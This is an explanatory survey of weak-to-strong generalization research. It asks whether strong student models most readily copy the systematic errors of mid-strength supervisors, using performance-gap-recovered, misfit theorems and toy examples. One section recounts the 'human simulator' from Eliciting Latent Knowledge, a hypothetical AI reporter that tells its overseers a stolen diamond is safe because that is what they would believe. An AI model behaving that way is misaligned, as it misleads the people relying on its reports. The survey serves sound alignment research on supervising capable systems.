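# Whether mid-strength supervisors produce the errors strong students most readily imitate

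## The hypothesis and the training setup it concerns

A capable model trained on labels from a less capable model often becomes more accurate than the model that wrote the labels, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. Researchers study it because people may one day have to train AI systems on tasks that the systems understand better than the people do. The labels would then contain mistakes, and the result of training would depend heavily on which of those mistakes the system learned.

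The conjecture is that a strong student copies its supervisor's mistakes most readily when the supervisor, the weaker party that writes the labels, is of middling strength. A very weak supervisor would make mistakes that look like noise, and a very strong one would make few mistakes. A middling supervisor would be good enough to be consistent but poor enough to be consistently wrong about something, so a capable student could learn its mistakes along with its correct answers. Nobody appears to have run an experiment designed to test the whole conjecture, but there is evidence on parts of it, much of it from one experimental setup.

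### The three-step setup

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced the setup as a stand-in for humans supervising systems more capable than themselves. They used language models of many sizes, pretrained on large amounts of text but not yet trained for a particular task. They first fine-tuned (further trained) a small model, the supervisor, on a task with the true answers. The supervisor then labelled new examples, and they fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on these weak labels alone. They also fine-tuned a copy of the same pretrained large model on true answers. This ceiling model shows what the student could have achieved with faultless labels.

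Burns and colleagues turned every item in the study's 22 language tasks into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. They split each dataset in half, keeping items that shared a question or passage together, then trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. The weak labels were probabilities, so the supervisor might give an answer a 0.7 chance of being correct. The test sets held equal numbers of both classes, so random guessing would score 50%, the lowest level of supervisor strength on these tasks. The study also covered chess puzzles and human preferences between chatbot replies. In the chess puzzles, the supervisor's label was a single move, and chance accuracy is far lower. A supervisor with 60% accuracy is therefore poor on the yes-or-no tasks but could be decent at chess.

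The training procedure does not mark which labels are wrong. The training loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, goes up whenever the student departs from a weak label, even when the label is wrong. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) calls it counterintuitive that a student trained explicitly to fit the weak labels does more than imitate them. In the OpenAI experiments, students beat their supervisors almost everywhere, though the margins varied widely between tasks.

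### Performance gap recovered

To compare those margins, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − supervisor score) / (ceiling score − supervisor score)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 10 points out of a possible 20, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 1 means that training the student on weak labels worked as well as training it on true labels would have.

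A student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0. It would give the supervisor's answer to every test question, right or wrong, so it would also get 60% correct, making the numerator zero. The training loss rewards exactly this behaviour. EleutherAI, a research group that has worked with the same setup, points out that this differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises individual training examples. PGR is measured on a separate test set, so a student can score 0 through imitation only if it has learned how the supervisor answers questions in general. Burns and colleagues expect this outcome with unlimited training data, but real students train briefly on limited data and imitate their supervisors only partially.

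A PGR of 0 does not prove that the student copied its supervisor. The student could match its supervisor's 60% score while making quite different mistakes. To detect copying, one has to count how often the student gave the same wrong answer as its supervisor. This count is the student's agreement on errors. It may still overstate copying, since the student might have made some of those mistakes without training on the weak labels.

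PGR also becomes noisier as the supervisor approaches the ceiling, because its denominator shrinks. If the ceiling is 80%, a one-point measurement error in the student's score moves the PGR by 0.05 with a supervisor at 60%, but by 0.5 with a supervisor at 78%. An apparent rise or fall in PGR among the strongest supervisors may therefore mean very little.

### The hypothesis as a chain of claims

Three hypothetical supervisors judge whether an answer is correct. The first guesses, so it is wrong half the time, and no feature of the question or the answer predicts when. The second has some knowledge of the subject but is biased towards long answers, so it passes long answers that are wrong and rejects short ones that are right. The third is reliable except on rare, difficult cases that have little in common.

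A student can learn nothing useful from the guesser, and it can't pick up a pattern of mistakes either. If the guesser were right slightly more often than chance, its random mistakes would tend to cancel out over many examples and leave a faint true signal. The third supervisor makes too few mistakes for the student to learn much from them. With the second, a student that takes length into account will predict the weak labels better than one that judges correctness alone, so training pushes the student towards the bias.

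The hypothesis generalises from this picture, and it needs three claims to hold together:

1. The errors of middling supervisors follow simple rules, more so than the errors of supervisors at either extreme.
2. Students can represent those rules.
3. Training on the weak labels makes students adopt them.

The claim about mid-strength supervisors is less secure than this picture suggests, because a supervisor's accuracy does not determine whether its errors follow a pattern. A supervisor that approves every answer scores 50% on a balanced test, the same as one that guesses at random, but its errors follow a simple rule. A supervisor that is right 95% of the time might make all its remaining mistakes for the same reason. Patterned errors are common. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) starts from the observation that weak supervisors in practice often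 have systematic biases, such as relying on features that only happen to accompany the right answer. This shows that such errors exist but leaves open whether they are concentrated among mid-strength supervisors.

Whether a student can represent a rule depends on the student as well as the supervisor. Theorists have linked the student's gain to its misfit, the disagreement with the weak labels that remains after training. In a small example constructed by Li and Cai (2026) in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, the supervisors in two cases have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending on whether the larger part of the supervisors' error is of a kind the student can express. If equally accurate supervisors can affect the student this differently, a curve of copying against accuracy will have a stable shape only where accuracy and the type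 of error vary together.

Adoption also depends on the training method. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues varied the method while keeping the same supervisor and student, both small open models. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents then searched for better methods and reached 0.97 in five days. Several of the agents' methods gave less weight to weak labels that conflicted with what the student had learned in pretraining. The gains were smaller elsewhere. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a PGR of 0.47 for the best method on coding tasks and no statistically significant improvement when the team tried it on a production model. Still, results on the chat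 task varied so widely with the same supervisor that the hypothesis can only be about supervisor strength with the training method held constant. The natural choice of method is plain fine-tuning on the weak labels.

"Middling" has no standard definition, but a workable one is a supervisor that performs clearly better than chance and clearly worse than the student's ceiling. Wen and colleagues chose their pair of models partly because the small one beat chance and performed much worse than the large one, so their supervisor was mid-strength by design. This choice has good practical reasons, but an experiment with one mid-strength supervisor cannot show that such supervisors are worse than weaker or stronger ones.

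### Three quantities that might peak

"Copying is worst in the middle" can mean at least three things. With a mid-strength supervisor, the student may copy errors on the largest fraction of all test questions, copy the largest share of the supervisor's errors, or leave the largest part of the performance gap unrecovered (the highest 1 − PGR).

The amount copied equals the supervisor's error rate multiplied by the share copied. If the supervisor makes mistakes on 40 of 100 questions and the student copies a quarter of those mistakes, the student copies 10 of them. If the ceiling model is perfect and the student makes no other mistakes, the student scores 90% and the PGR is (90 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.75. The shortfall from 1 is 0.25, which equals the share copied.

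In real cases, however, the ceiling model also makes mistakes, which the student is likely to make too. Very noisy labels can also keep the student from learning the task well, even if it copies almost nothing. The table below uses invented figures to show how far the three quantities can diverge, assuming a ceiling model that is right 90% of the time.

| Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Errors copied, per 1,000 questions | Share of supervisor's errors copied | PGR | Shortfall (1 − PGR) |
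|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 65.5% | 45 | 10% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 82% | 75 | 25% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 84% | 60 | 30% | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The student of the 70% supervisor copies the largest number of errors. The share copied is highest with the 80% supervisor, and the shortfall is highest with the 55% supervisor, whose student makes 300 mistakes unrelated to copying per 1,000 questions. The mid-strength supervisor has the best PGR of the three.

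The word "readily" in the hypothesis suggests that it concerns the share of a supervisor's errors that the student copies. Someone deciding whether to rely on the trained system would care more about the number copied, because that is how many wrong answers the supervisor has passed on. The headline figure in the experiments is usually PGR, which measures neither directly. Whether or not PGR dips for mid-strength supervisors would therefore not by itself confirm or refute the hypothesis.

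### Where the worry comes from

The fear that a trained system might learn its supervisor's mistakes predates these experiments. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on answers they gave after watching the videos.

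Training could produce two different reporters. A "direct translator" bases its answer on what the predictor has inferred about the vault. A "human simulator" answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. If a thief rigs the camera well enough to fool any viewer, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

As long as people label every training video correctly, both reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, fit the labels equally well. If people make a predictable mistake, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces the mistake and the direct translator does not. Christiano and colleagues accept that any systematic error could therefore be a problem. They also think a training method that already favoured honest answers could withstand a small number of errors. For instance, if 10,000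 examples were enough to train the honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable.

Their argument considers worst cases and assumes nothing about how good the supervisor is, but it has implications for supervisor strength. A human simulator must contain a model of how the person reasons, so a simpler reasoner is easier to simulate. The complexity of a direct translator depends instead on how far the system's internal concepts are from human ones. Taken alone, this suggests that the simplest supervisors are the easiest to copy and that copying should decline steadily as supervisors improve. To predict a peak in the middle, one must also assume that the weakest supervisors behave too erratically to be simulated.

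Burns and colleagues brought the idea into their experiments. They wrote that if weak labels contain systematic errors that are easy to learn, the student could learn to imitate them, and they cited the human simulator as the theoretical version of the same concern. Their remark does not depend on which supervisors make such errors most often. The mid-strength hypothesis adds the claim that mid-strength supervisors do.

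They also noted that their results might look too good because their students had no pretraining in imitating small language models, whereas a future system trained on large amounts of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people say. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), repeats the caution that future models may imitate human errors more easily than today's strong models imitate the errors of weak ones. A low rate of copying between two language models is therefore only weak evidence that a system trained on human judgments would copy as little.

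## When the student can represent the supervisor's errors

A student can copy an error only if it can represent that error. The second claim in the argument for the hypothesis is that students can represent their supervisors' errors, and the mathematics is more developed for this claim than for the others. For an idealised student, theorists can calculate exactly which part of a supervisor's error the student will copy.

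### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied tasks whose answer is a number, such as the solubility of a molecule. They measured error as the squared difference between prediction and truth, averaged over all inputs. In their model, pretraining gives the student a fixed set of features, which are numbers it computes from each input, and fine-tuning only chooses how to combine them into a prediction. The student's function class is the set of all input-output rules that fine-tuning can produce. If fine-tuning adjusts only the last layer of a neural network, the class contains every weighted sum of the features.

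The theorem has three conditions:

- The class is convex, which means that any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in the class. Weighted sums of features satisfy this.
- The true function lies in the class, a condition called realizability.
- Training finds the function in the class with the smallest average squared difference from the supervisor's predictions, over the whole data distribution and not only over a sample.

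Under these conditions,

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

where misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 10 and the misfit is 3, the student's error is at most 7. Misfit is never negative, so the student is never worse than its supervisor. The supervisor itself can be any function, good or bad, inside the class or outside it.

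Misfit helps because the student fits the labels as closely as its class allows, so any remaining disagreement comes from what the class cannot express. The class contains the truth, so the student did not have to give up any of the truth to fit the labels this closely.

### The proof as a projection

Let f be the true function, g the supervisor and s the trained student. Let ⟨a, b⟩ be the average of a(x) × b(x) over the inputs x, and let ‖a‖² be ⟨a, a⟩. The supervisor's error is ‖g − f‖², the student's error is ‖s − f‖² and the misfit is ‖g − s‖². The proof treats functions as points in space and these three quantities as squared distances between them.

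1. Training makes s the point in the class nearest to g, known as the projection of g onto the class.
2. For any t between 0 and 1, the function s + t(f − s) lies part of the way from the student to the truth. Both ends are in the class, so by convexity this function is too.
3. Since s is the nearest point to g, a step from s towards the truth cannot end up nearer: ‖g − s − t(f − s)‖² ≥ ‖g − s‖².
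4. Expanding the left side and cancelling ‖g − s‖² leaves t²‖f − s‖² − 2t⟨g − s, f − s⟩ ≥ 0. Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero gives ⟨g − s, f − s⟩ ≤ 0.
5. The supervisor's error expands to ‖g − f‖² = ‖g − s‖² + ‖f − s‖² − 2⟨g − s, f − s⟩. By step 4, the last term adds zero or more, so ‖g − f‖² ≥ ‖g − s‖² + ‖f − s‖². Moving the misfit to the other side gives the theorem.

Geometrically, the supervisor, the student and the truth form a triangle whose angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. The angle is exactly 90 degrees whenever the class contains all weighted sums of the features, because the student can then move away from the truth as freely as towards it, so the product in step 4 must be zero. In that case, the gain equals the misfit by Pythagoras' theorem.

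Charikar and colleagues found nearly this equality in simulations. They pretrained two-layer networks as supervisors and eight-layer networks as students, then fine-tuned only the last layer of each on 100 artificial tasks. The gain on each task was close to the misfit. They saw the same pattern when they predicted properties of real molecules and when they added a nonlinear step after the last layer. The theorem doesn't cover the nonlinear case because the added step makes the class non-convex.

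### Three supervisors with the same error

If the supervisor's function lies in the student's class, minimising the distance to the supervisor selects that same function. The student then imitates the supervisor perfectly, including its errors, so the misfit is zero and the student gains nothing.

Most supervisors fall between this case and the opposite one, in which the student reproduces none of the error. A small example shows both extremes and a mixture. Let u be +1 if an answer is correct and −1 if it is not. Let z be +1 for long answers and −1 for short ones. Let v be a quirk of the supervisor, also worth +1 or −1, that the student's features do not record. If the three are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1, then ‖u‖², ‖z‖² and ‖v‖² all equal 1 and the average product of any two is zero, so they behave like three perpendicular unit vectors.

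The truth is u, and the student can represent any weighted sum of u and z. Projecting a supervisor onto this class deletes its v term.

| Supervisor | Supervisor error | Trained student | Misfit | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u + 2v | 4 | u | 4 | 0 |
| u + 2z | 4 | u + 2z | 0 | 4 |
| u + z + √3v | 1 + 3 = 4 | u + z | 3 | 1 |

All three supervisors have an error of 4, but their students' errors are 0, 4 and 1. The first supervisor's error comes from a quirk that the student cannot represent, so the student learns the truth. The second supervisor's error comes from a length bias, which the student can represent and copies in full. The third supervisor's student copies only the length bias.

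The error figures are large to keep the arithmetic simple. For comparison, a supervisor that always answered zero would have an error of only 1. Shrinking every error term by the same factor would leave the proportions unchanged.

When fine-tuning can only recombine existing features, a stronger model may be unable to express everything a weaker one computes. For example, a small network may respond to some accident of its own training that the larger network has no feature for. Almost any language model, however, will have features that track length. By this reasoning, a student is most likely to be able to represent supervisor errors based on obvious properties of the input, although the theorem does not specify which errors are obvious.

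### Transmitted and filtered error

In the example, the student's class contained the true function, but real students make some errors even when they train on true labels. Li and Cai's exact accounting allows for these errors. It applies to squared error when the student's class contains all weighted sums of its features and training reaches the minimiser.

They split the supervisor's error into two perpendicular parts. The transmitted part lies inside the student's class, and the student copies all of it. The filtered part lies outside, and the student copies none of it. Let T and F be the average squares of these parts. Let A be the floor, the error that would remain if the student trained on true labels. Then

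supervisor error = T + F

student error = A + T

gain = F − A

Projecting the supervisor's function onto the student's class gives the projection of the truth plus the transmitted error. The student therefore differs from the truth by including the transmitted error and lacking the part of the truth that its class cannot express. The transmitted error lies inside the class and the missing part is perpendicular to it, so their squares add up to T + A.

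When A is zero, F equals the misfit and the accounting reduces to the equality case of Charikar and colleagues' theorem. When A is positive, the student can be worse than its supervisor, because it removes the filtered error F but adds the floor A. It improves on the supervisor only if F is larger than A.

The earlier case, with an average supervisor error of 5 and student errors of 3 and 6, uses these formulas. Li and Cai set the floor at 2 and construct two pairs of supervisors. Each supervisor's error lies either entirely inside or entirely outside the student's class.

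| Group | Where the error lies | Supervisor error | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filterable | Outside the class | 8 | 2 |
| Filterable | Inside the class | 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Imitable | Inside the class | 8 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| Imitable | Outside the class | 2 | 2 |

Supervisors average 5 in both groups. Students average 3 in the filterable group, 2 better than their supervisors, and 6 in the imitable group, 1 worse. Within the filterable group, the less accurate supervisor even produces the more accurate student.

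The same split connects representable error to performance gap recovered. If one computes PGR from squared errors, with the ceiling model's error equal to A, then

1 − PGR = T / (T + F − A)

If the floor is zero, the shortfall is the share of the supervisor's error that is transmitted. The three supervisors in the u, z, v example would then have PGRs of 1, 0 and 0.75. If the floor is positive, the denominator shrinks as the supervisor approaches the ceiling, so the shortfall can be large even when the student copies very little.

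*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a related account of linear regression that learns in small steps, in which the student filters noise in the supervisor's training.

### Misfit when the truth lies outside the class

Charikar and colleagues point out that in the realizable case, the kind of disagreement in the misfit makes no difference, because all of it moves the student towards the truth. This stops being true once there is a floor. The student may then disagree with a weak label because the label is wrong, or because the label is right in a way the student cannot express.

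Li and Cai construct an example with the same three directions and a student that again represents u and z. The supervisor is 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z and the misfit is 1. If the truth is ½u + v, the supervisor has the v term right and the student loses it. The supervisor's error is then 3.25 and the student's is 4.25. If the truth is −½u − v, the supervisor has the v term wrong, so dropping it helps the student. The supervisor's error is then 11.25 and the student's is 8.25. The weak labels, the trained student and the misfit are the same in both cases, yet the student's error is 1 higher than the supervisor's in the first and 3 lower in the second.

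Nobody could tell these cases apart without true labels, however many unlabelled inputs they had. Li and Cai show that a limited number of true labels would be enough to distinguish them.

In simulations by Charikar and colleagues, misfit sometimes measured a loss in the student's accuracy instead of a gain. When they swapped the roles and had eight-layer networks supervise two-layer ones, the supervisors' labels were nearly correct and the misfit matched the accuracy the students lost. They then went back to two-layer supervisors and eight-layer students, but cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. The two-layer networks now learned the better features, and misfit again measured a loss. They conclude that "weak" and "strong" should refer to the quality of a model's features and not only to how complex its functions can be.

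Their theorem also has a looser version for imperfect students that see a finite sample. It adds three terms to the upper bound on the student's error. One is proportional to the square root of the floor. The other two shrink with the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels. These terms can be large in practice. For some supervisors in the solubility data, the bound without them, supervisor error minus misfit, was below zero, which is impossible for a squared error.

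Misfit is therefore a good measure of rejected errors only if the student could have learned the task almost perfectly from true labels. Otherwise, a high misfit may also reflect the student's inability to learn the task.

### From squared error to classification

On yes-or-no questions, students usually train with cross-entropy, a loss that penalises them for giving a low probability to the labelled answer. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to this setting. The proof above relies on a Pythagorean inequality for nearest points, and they noted that a similar inequality holds for a family of measures called Bregman divergences. One of these is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions and differs from cross-entropy only by an amount the student cannot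 influence.

If the class is convex and contains the truth, and training reaches the minimum, they show that

student cross-entropy ≤ supervisor cross-entropy − KL(student ‖ supervisor)

The two cross-entropies compare the student and the supervisor with the truth, and the KL term is the misfit. Mulgund and Pabbaraju observe that here too, if the supervisor's function is in the student's function class, the student copies the supervisor exactly and the misfit is zero.

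The theorem's guarantee does not cover a student that minimises the ordinary fine-tuning loss, because KL divergence is not symmetric and the theorem requires it in the opposite direction. If the supervisor gives one of two possible answers a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.5, the ordinary loss, KL(supervisor ‖ student), is about 0.64. The theorem's version, KL(student ‖ supervisor), is about 1.61, so it penalises the student more for being less confident than the supervisor.

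The other complication is that classifiers rarely form a convex class. A standard classifier passes a weighted sum of features through an S-shaped curve to get a probability, and the average of two such curves is generally not a curve of the same kind. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address this by training k classifiers on the student's features and averaging their probabilities. The inequality then holds with an extra error term of order 1/√k, as long as the classifiers do not give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. With c possible answers, the term is of order √(c/k), so quadrupling the number of classifiers halves it, while going from 2 answers to 1,000 with k fixed makes it about 22 times larger.

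Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested this recipe with k = 100 on four language datasets. The smallest GPT-2 model supervised three larger GPT-2 models, and every student ended with a lower loss than the supervisor. Larger students had higher misfit and lower loss. Under the theorem, the gain should be at least as large as the misfit, apart from the error term, but the misfit was larger than the gain. They attribute much of the discrepancy to the floor, since even students trained on true labels had a substantial loss. When they treated the best such student's predictions as the truth, gain and misfit agreed more closely.

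A lower loss also doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. In the u, z, v example, suppose a positive prediction means "correct" and a negative one means "incorrect". The supervisor u + z + √3v is then right 75% of the time. Its student, u + z, has a quarter of the squared error, but it is right on half the questions and gives exactly zero on the rest, so it also scores 75% if coin flips break the ties. The supervisors u + 2v and u + 2z both score 50%, although they have the same squared error as the first supervisor. Two measures of strength can therefore rank the same supervisors differently.

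### Replacing one supervisor with an average

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed the conditions that the class be convex and contain the truth. In return, their result holds only on average over many random training runs of the supervisor and the student, and it contains a remainder that may cancel the benefit of misfit:

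average student error ≤ average supervisor error − average misfit + remainder

For squared error, the remainder has an explicit form. Many different supervisors could have led to the same trained student, and the remainder depends on how far that student is from their average. If the student matches the average exactly, the remainder is zero and the student's gain equals the supervisors' variance around that average.

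Such a student therefore copies the errors that all the supervisors share and loses those that differ between them, such as errors from random variation between training runs. If every small model of a given type favours long answers, averaging over them leaves that patterned error in place.

Xu and colleagues approximated the average by combining supervisors fine-tuned on separate portions of the data. Students of the combined supervisors had a lower test loss than students of single ones, mainly because their predictions varied less. But most of the loss was bias, the error that remains in the average prediction, and a shared pattern would appear there.

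They also criticise the earlier theorems for assuming that the truth lies in the student's class without explaining why a larger student should help. In Li and Cai's accounting, adding functions to a class can only lower the floor A, because the student can express more of the truth, and can only raise the transmitted error T, because the student can also express more of the supervisor's error. Misfit can only fall, yet in Mulgund and Pabbaraju's experiments it rose with the size of the student. A likely reason is that a larger pretrained model has different features, rather than the smaller model's features plus some extra ones. The larger students may also have stopped further from the minimum, since the reversed loss is hard to minimise.

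### Where supervisor strength would enter

In all of these results, the supervisor is either one fixed function or a random draw from a fixed distribution, and none has a variable for supervisor strength. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes misfit and similar quantities as properties of a fixed pair of predictors, so the same supervisor can have a high misfit with one student and none with another. The next table gives the errors of four different students in the u, z, v example.

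| Student can represent | Supervisor u + 2v | Supervisor u + 2z | Supervisor u + z + √3v |
|---|---|---|---|
| u only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u and z | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| u and v | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| u, z and v | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A supervisor whose errors one student copies in full may thus be harmless to another.

The supervisor's error only loosely limits the student's. Li and Cai prove that, for a given floor A and supervisor error R, the student's error can be anywhere from A to A + R. With a floor of 2 and a supervisor error of 5, it could be between 2 and 7. If the floor is above zero but below the supervisor's error, these two numbers don't determine whether the student will outperform its supervisor.

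A danger zone would be a range of supervisor strengths in which the transmitted share, T / (T + F), is higher than it is for weaker or stronger supervisors. Someone more concerned with the total damage would look for a peak in T instead. The mathematics allows such a zone to be anywhere. Suppose a weak, a middling and a strong supervisor have errors of 9, 4 and 1, and the student represents u and z. If the supervisors' functions are u + 3v, u + 2z and u + v, the student copies only the middling supervisor's error. If they are u + 3z, u + 2v and u + z, it copies only the errors of the weak and strong supervisors. The theorems give no reason for errors to move into the student's class as supervisors improve from very weak to middling, and out of it again as they become strong, so predicting a peak in the middle requires a separate argument.

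### The assumption of complete training

The last row of that table makes it hard to apply the theory directly to large language models. A student that can represent its supervisor exactly copies all of the supervisor's errors, whatever the supervisor's strength. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of their students, which gave the students far more freedom than training only a new last layer would have. If those students could represent their supervisors almost exactly, the theory predicts a PGR close to zero, but the experiments found gains.

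Even these students may have been unable to represent some of the supervisors' errors. Limited data and regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions, can also keep a real student from reaching the minimiser that the theorem assumes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* includes a case in which the supervisor and the student have the same function class, so the student could represent all of the supervisor's errors. Training on a finite number of weak labels still lets the student outperform the supervisor. The transmitted part of an error is therefore what a student would copy if it reached the theorem's minimiser, and actual students may copy much less.

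## Why students fail to copy errors they could represent

Distillation provides some of the clearest evidence that students copy less than they could. In distillation, researchers train a student model on the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each answer. Stanton and colleagues (2021) found that students do not match their teachers closely even when they share the same architecture and could in principle reproduce the teacher exactly. Students that did match closely sometimes performed worse on new data. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, examined more than 20 image and text settings and found that the mismatch usually followed a pattern. In the image settings, for example, students were even less confident than their teachers on inputs where the teachers had low confidence.

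How much of a representable error a student copies depends on the error's learnability, meaning how easily the student can learn it with the available data and training time.

### Larger students agree less with their supervisors' errors

Burns and colleagues measured how often students gave the same answers as their supervisors. Agreement was high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if the two share some mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 80, the student must repeat at least 10 of the supervisor's 30 errors.

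Students' agreement with their supervisors fell as the students became larger relative to them, including on questions the supervisors got wrong. Greater capacity alone would have increased agreement.

The trend is weaker evidence about copying than it looks. On a yes-or-no question, a student that disagrees with a supervisor's wrong answer is right, so the rate at which it agrees with the supervisor's errors is the same as its own error rate on the questions the supervisor got wrong. Larger students might do better on those questions whatever labels they were trained on. The result also dates from 2023, when the largest students were GPT-4 models, and it may not extend to much more capable ones.

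### Training learns dominant directions first

A model represents each input as a list of numbers, or equivalently a point in space. These points spread out much more along some directions than others. The eigenvalue λ of a direction measures this spread, and directions with large eigenvalues are called dominant.

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns dominant directions faster. For linear regression that starts from zero, Nagarajan and colleagues give the fraction of the labels' pattern that a model has absorbed along a direction after training for time t:

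fraction absorbed = 1 − e^(−λt)

At t = 5, a direction with λ = 1 is 99% learned, while one with λ = 0.01 is 5% learned. The second direction reaches 99% only at t = 500.

The supervisor u + 2z from the previous section shows how this affects copying. Here u is the truth (correctness), 2z is the supervisor's length bias, and the student can represent both. The table gives the student's error after different amounts of training.

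| Dominant direction (λ = 1) | Minor direction (λ = 0.01) | Error at t = 5 | Error at t = 50 | Error at t = 500 | Unlimited training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, u | Length, z | 0.01 | 0.62 | 3.95 | 4 |
| Length, z | Correctness, u | 4.85 | 4.37 | 4.00 | 4 |

A student stopped at t = 5 has learned the task and almost none of the bias when correctness is dominant. When length is dominant, it has learned the bias but almost nothing about correctness, so it is worse than its supervisor. Both rows use the same labels and the same function class for the student.

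Early stopping thus filters out whatever lies in minor directions, whether or not it is correct. Regularisation has a similar effect. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, multiplies the component along each direction by λ / (λ + penalty), so it shrinks the components along minor directions most.

Li and Cai give an exact formula for students that filter in this partial way. Suppose that along one direction the truth has size a, the supervisor's error has size e, and training multiplies the labels by m. The student's squared error in that direction is then

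(m·e − (1 − m)·a)²

The first term is the part of the supervisor's error that the student copies, and the second is the part of the truth that it fails to learn. The two can cancel, as they do when a, e and m are 1, 1 and 0.5. The supervisor's label is then twice the true value, the student's output is half the label, and the student's error is zero. If the student had trained on true labels, its error would have been 0.25. Copying part of an error can therefore help a student that has not trained for long enough.

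Wu and colleagues analyse students that see each of n weakly labelled examples once. They count a direction as learned if its eigenvalue is greater than

δ · log₂(n) / (4γn)

where γ is the initial step size and δ is any number between 0 and ½. In their upper bound on the student's error, supervisor error in the learned directions has a weight of ½, which means that the student inherits it in full. Supervisor error in the other directions has a weight of 2δ². With δ = 0.1, this is only 4% of the first weight.

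With more examples, the threshold falls and the student inherits errors in more directions, but it also damps the remaining errors more strongly. The best stopping point is therefore in between, as it was in Wu and colleagues' simulations. To guarantee that the student will beat its supervisor, they assume that the truth lies in a few dominant directions. They argue that this is realistic for fine-tuning on a specific task, but it could fail for a task that depends on subtle features.

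### Errors that a student memorises without copying

Even a student that fits its weak labels almost perfectly may not repeat their errors on new inputs. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied models that learn a linear function of fixed features. They divide each model's representation into a principal part, whose behaviour on the training sample reflects the wider population, and a remainder that has little effect on new inputs. Their main result is

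prediction gap ≈ ‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖² / n

The prediction gap is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the ceiling model's. The vector y lists the n true labels. P_w and P_s approximately project onto the patterns that the supervisor and the student, respectively, can produce from their principal parts. So (I − P_w)y is the part of the labels that the supervisor fails to learn, and applying P_s to it keeps only what the student could have learned.

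In one of their examples, the true label y is a random number with variance 1. The supervisor's main feature mixes y with unrelated noise ζ, so its predictions are about 0.6y + 0.49ζ. The shortfall of 0.4y contributes 0.16 to the squared error and the noise contributes 0.24, for a total of 0.40.

The student's main feature is y itself, but it also has a huge number of tiny random features. It can use these to memorise the ζ part of every training label, so its training error is close to zero. On new inputs the tiny features contribute almost nothing, so the student predicts about 0.6y, with an error of 0.16. Researchers call this benign overfitting.

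In this example, the share of the supervisor's error that the student copies falls steadily as the supervisor improves, with no peak at middling strength. If the supervisor's error is E, the student's is E², so the share copied is E. On a yes-or-no task that depended only on whether y was positive, the copied error would not matter, because the student's prediction, 0.6y, always has the right sign. The supervisor's prediction has the right sign only about 78% of the time.

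Xue and colleagues also tested a label-free version of their formula, using 150 small networks as supervisors on molecular tasks, 22 text-embedding models and 28 language models. The students' errors closely followed the predicted overlap. Among the language models with smaller representations, the overlap predicted student error much better than the size of the supervisor's representation did. These tests measured total error, so they support the account but don't show that the students repeated particular mistakes.

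Whether a student can correct its supervisor also depends on why the supervisor is weak. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) let the supervisor and the student both use ridge regression on the same inputs, so the student could represent any supervisor exactly. They proved that the student can do better only if the supervisor's penalty was too small. Such a supervisor has fitted noise, which more regularisation can remove. A supervisor with too large a penalty has shrunk the true coefficients too much, and the student can only shrink them further. Of two equally inaccurate supervisors, the student may therefore be able to correct only one.

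### The pretrained prior

Burns and colleagues proposed that students do well because pretraining has already made the true task more salient, or easier to find, than the supervisor's imperfect rules. In EleutherAI's Bayesian interpretation, the weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's heuristic than for the truth, because the heuristic predicts them better, but the student starts with a higher prior probability on the truth.

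A small calculation shows how a student's prior might trade off against the labels. Suppose the student is a Bayesian learner with only two possible rules, the truth and the supervisor's heuristic, and assumes that labels follow whichever rule is right 90% of the time. Examples on which the rules agree don't change the odds. Where they differ, each label that matches the heuristic multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. If the prior odds are a million to one for the truth, seven such labels are enough to make the heuristic more probable.

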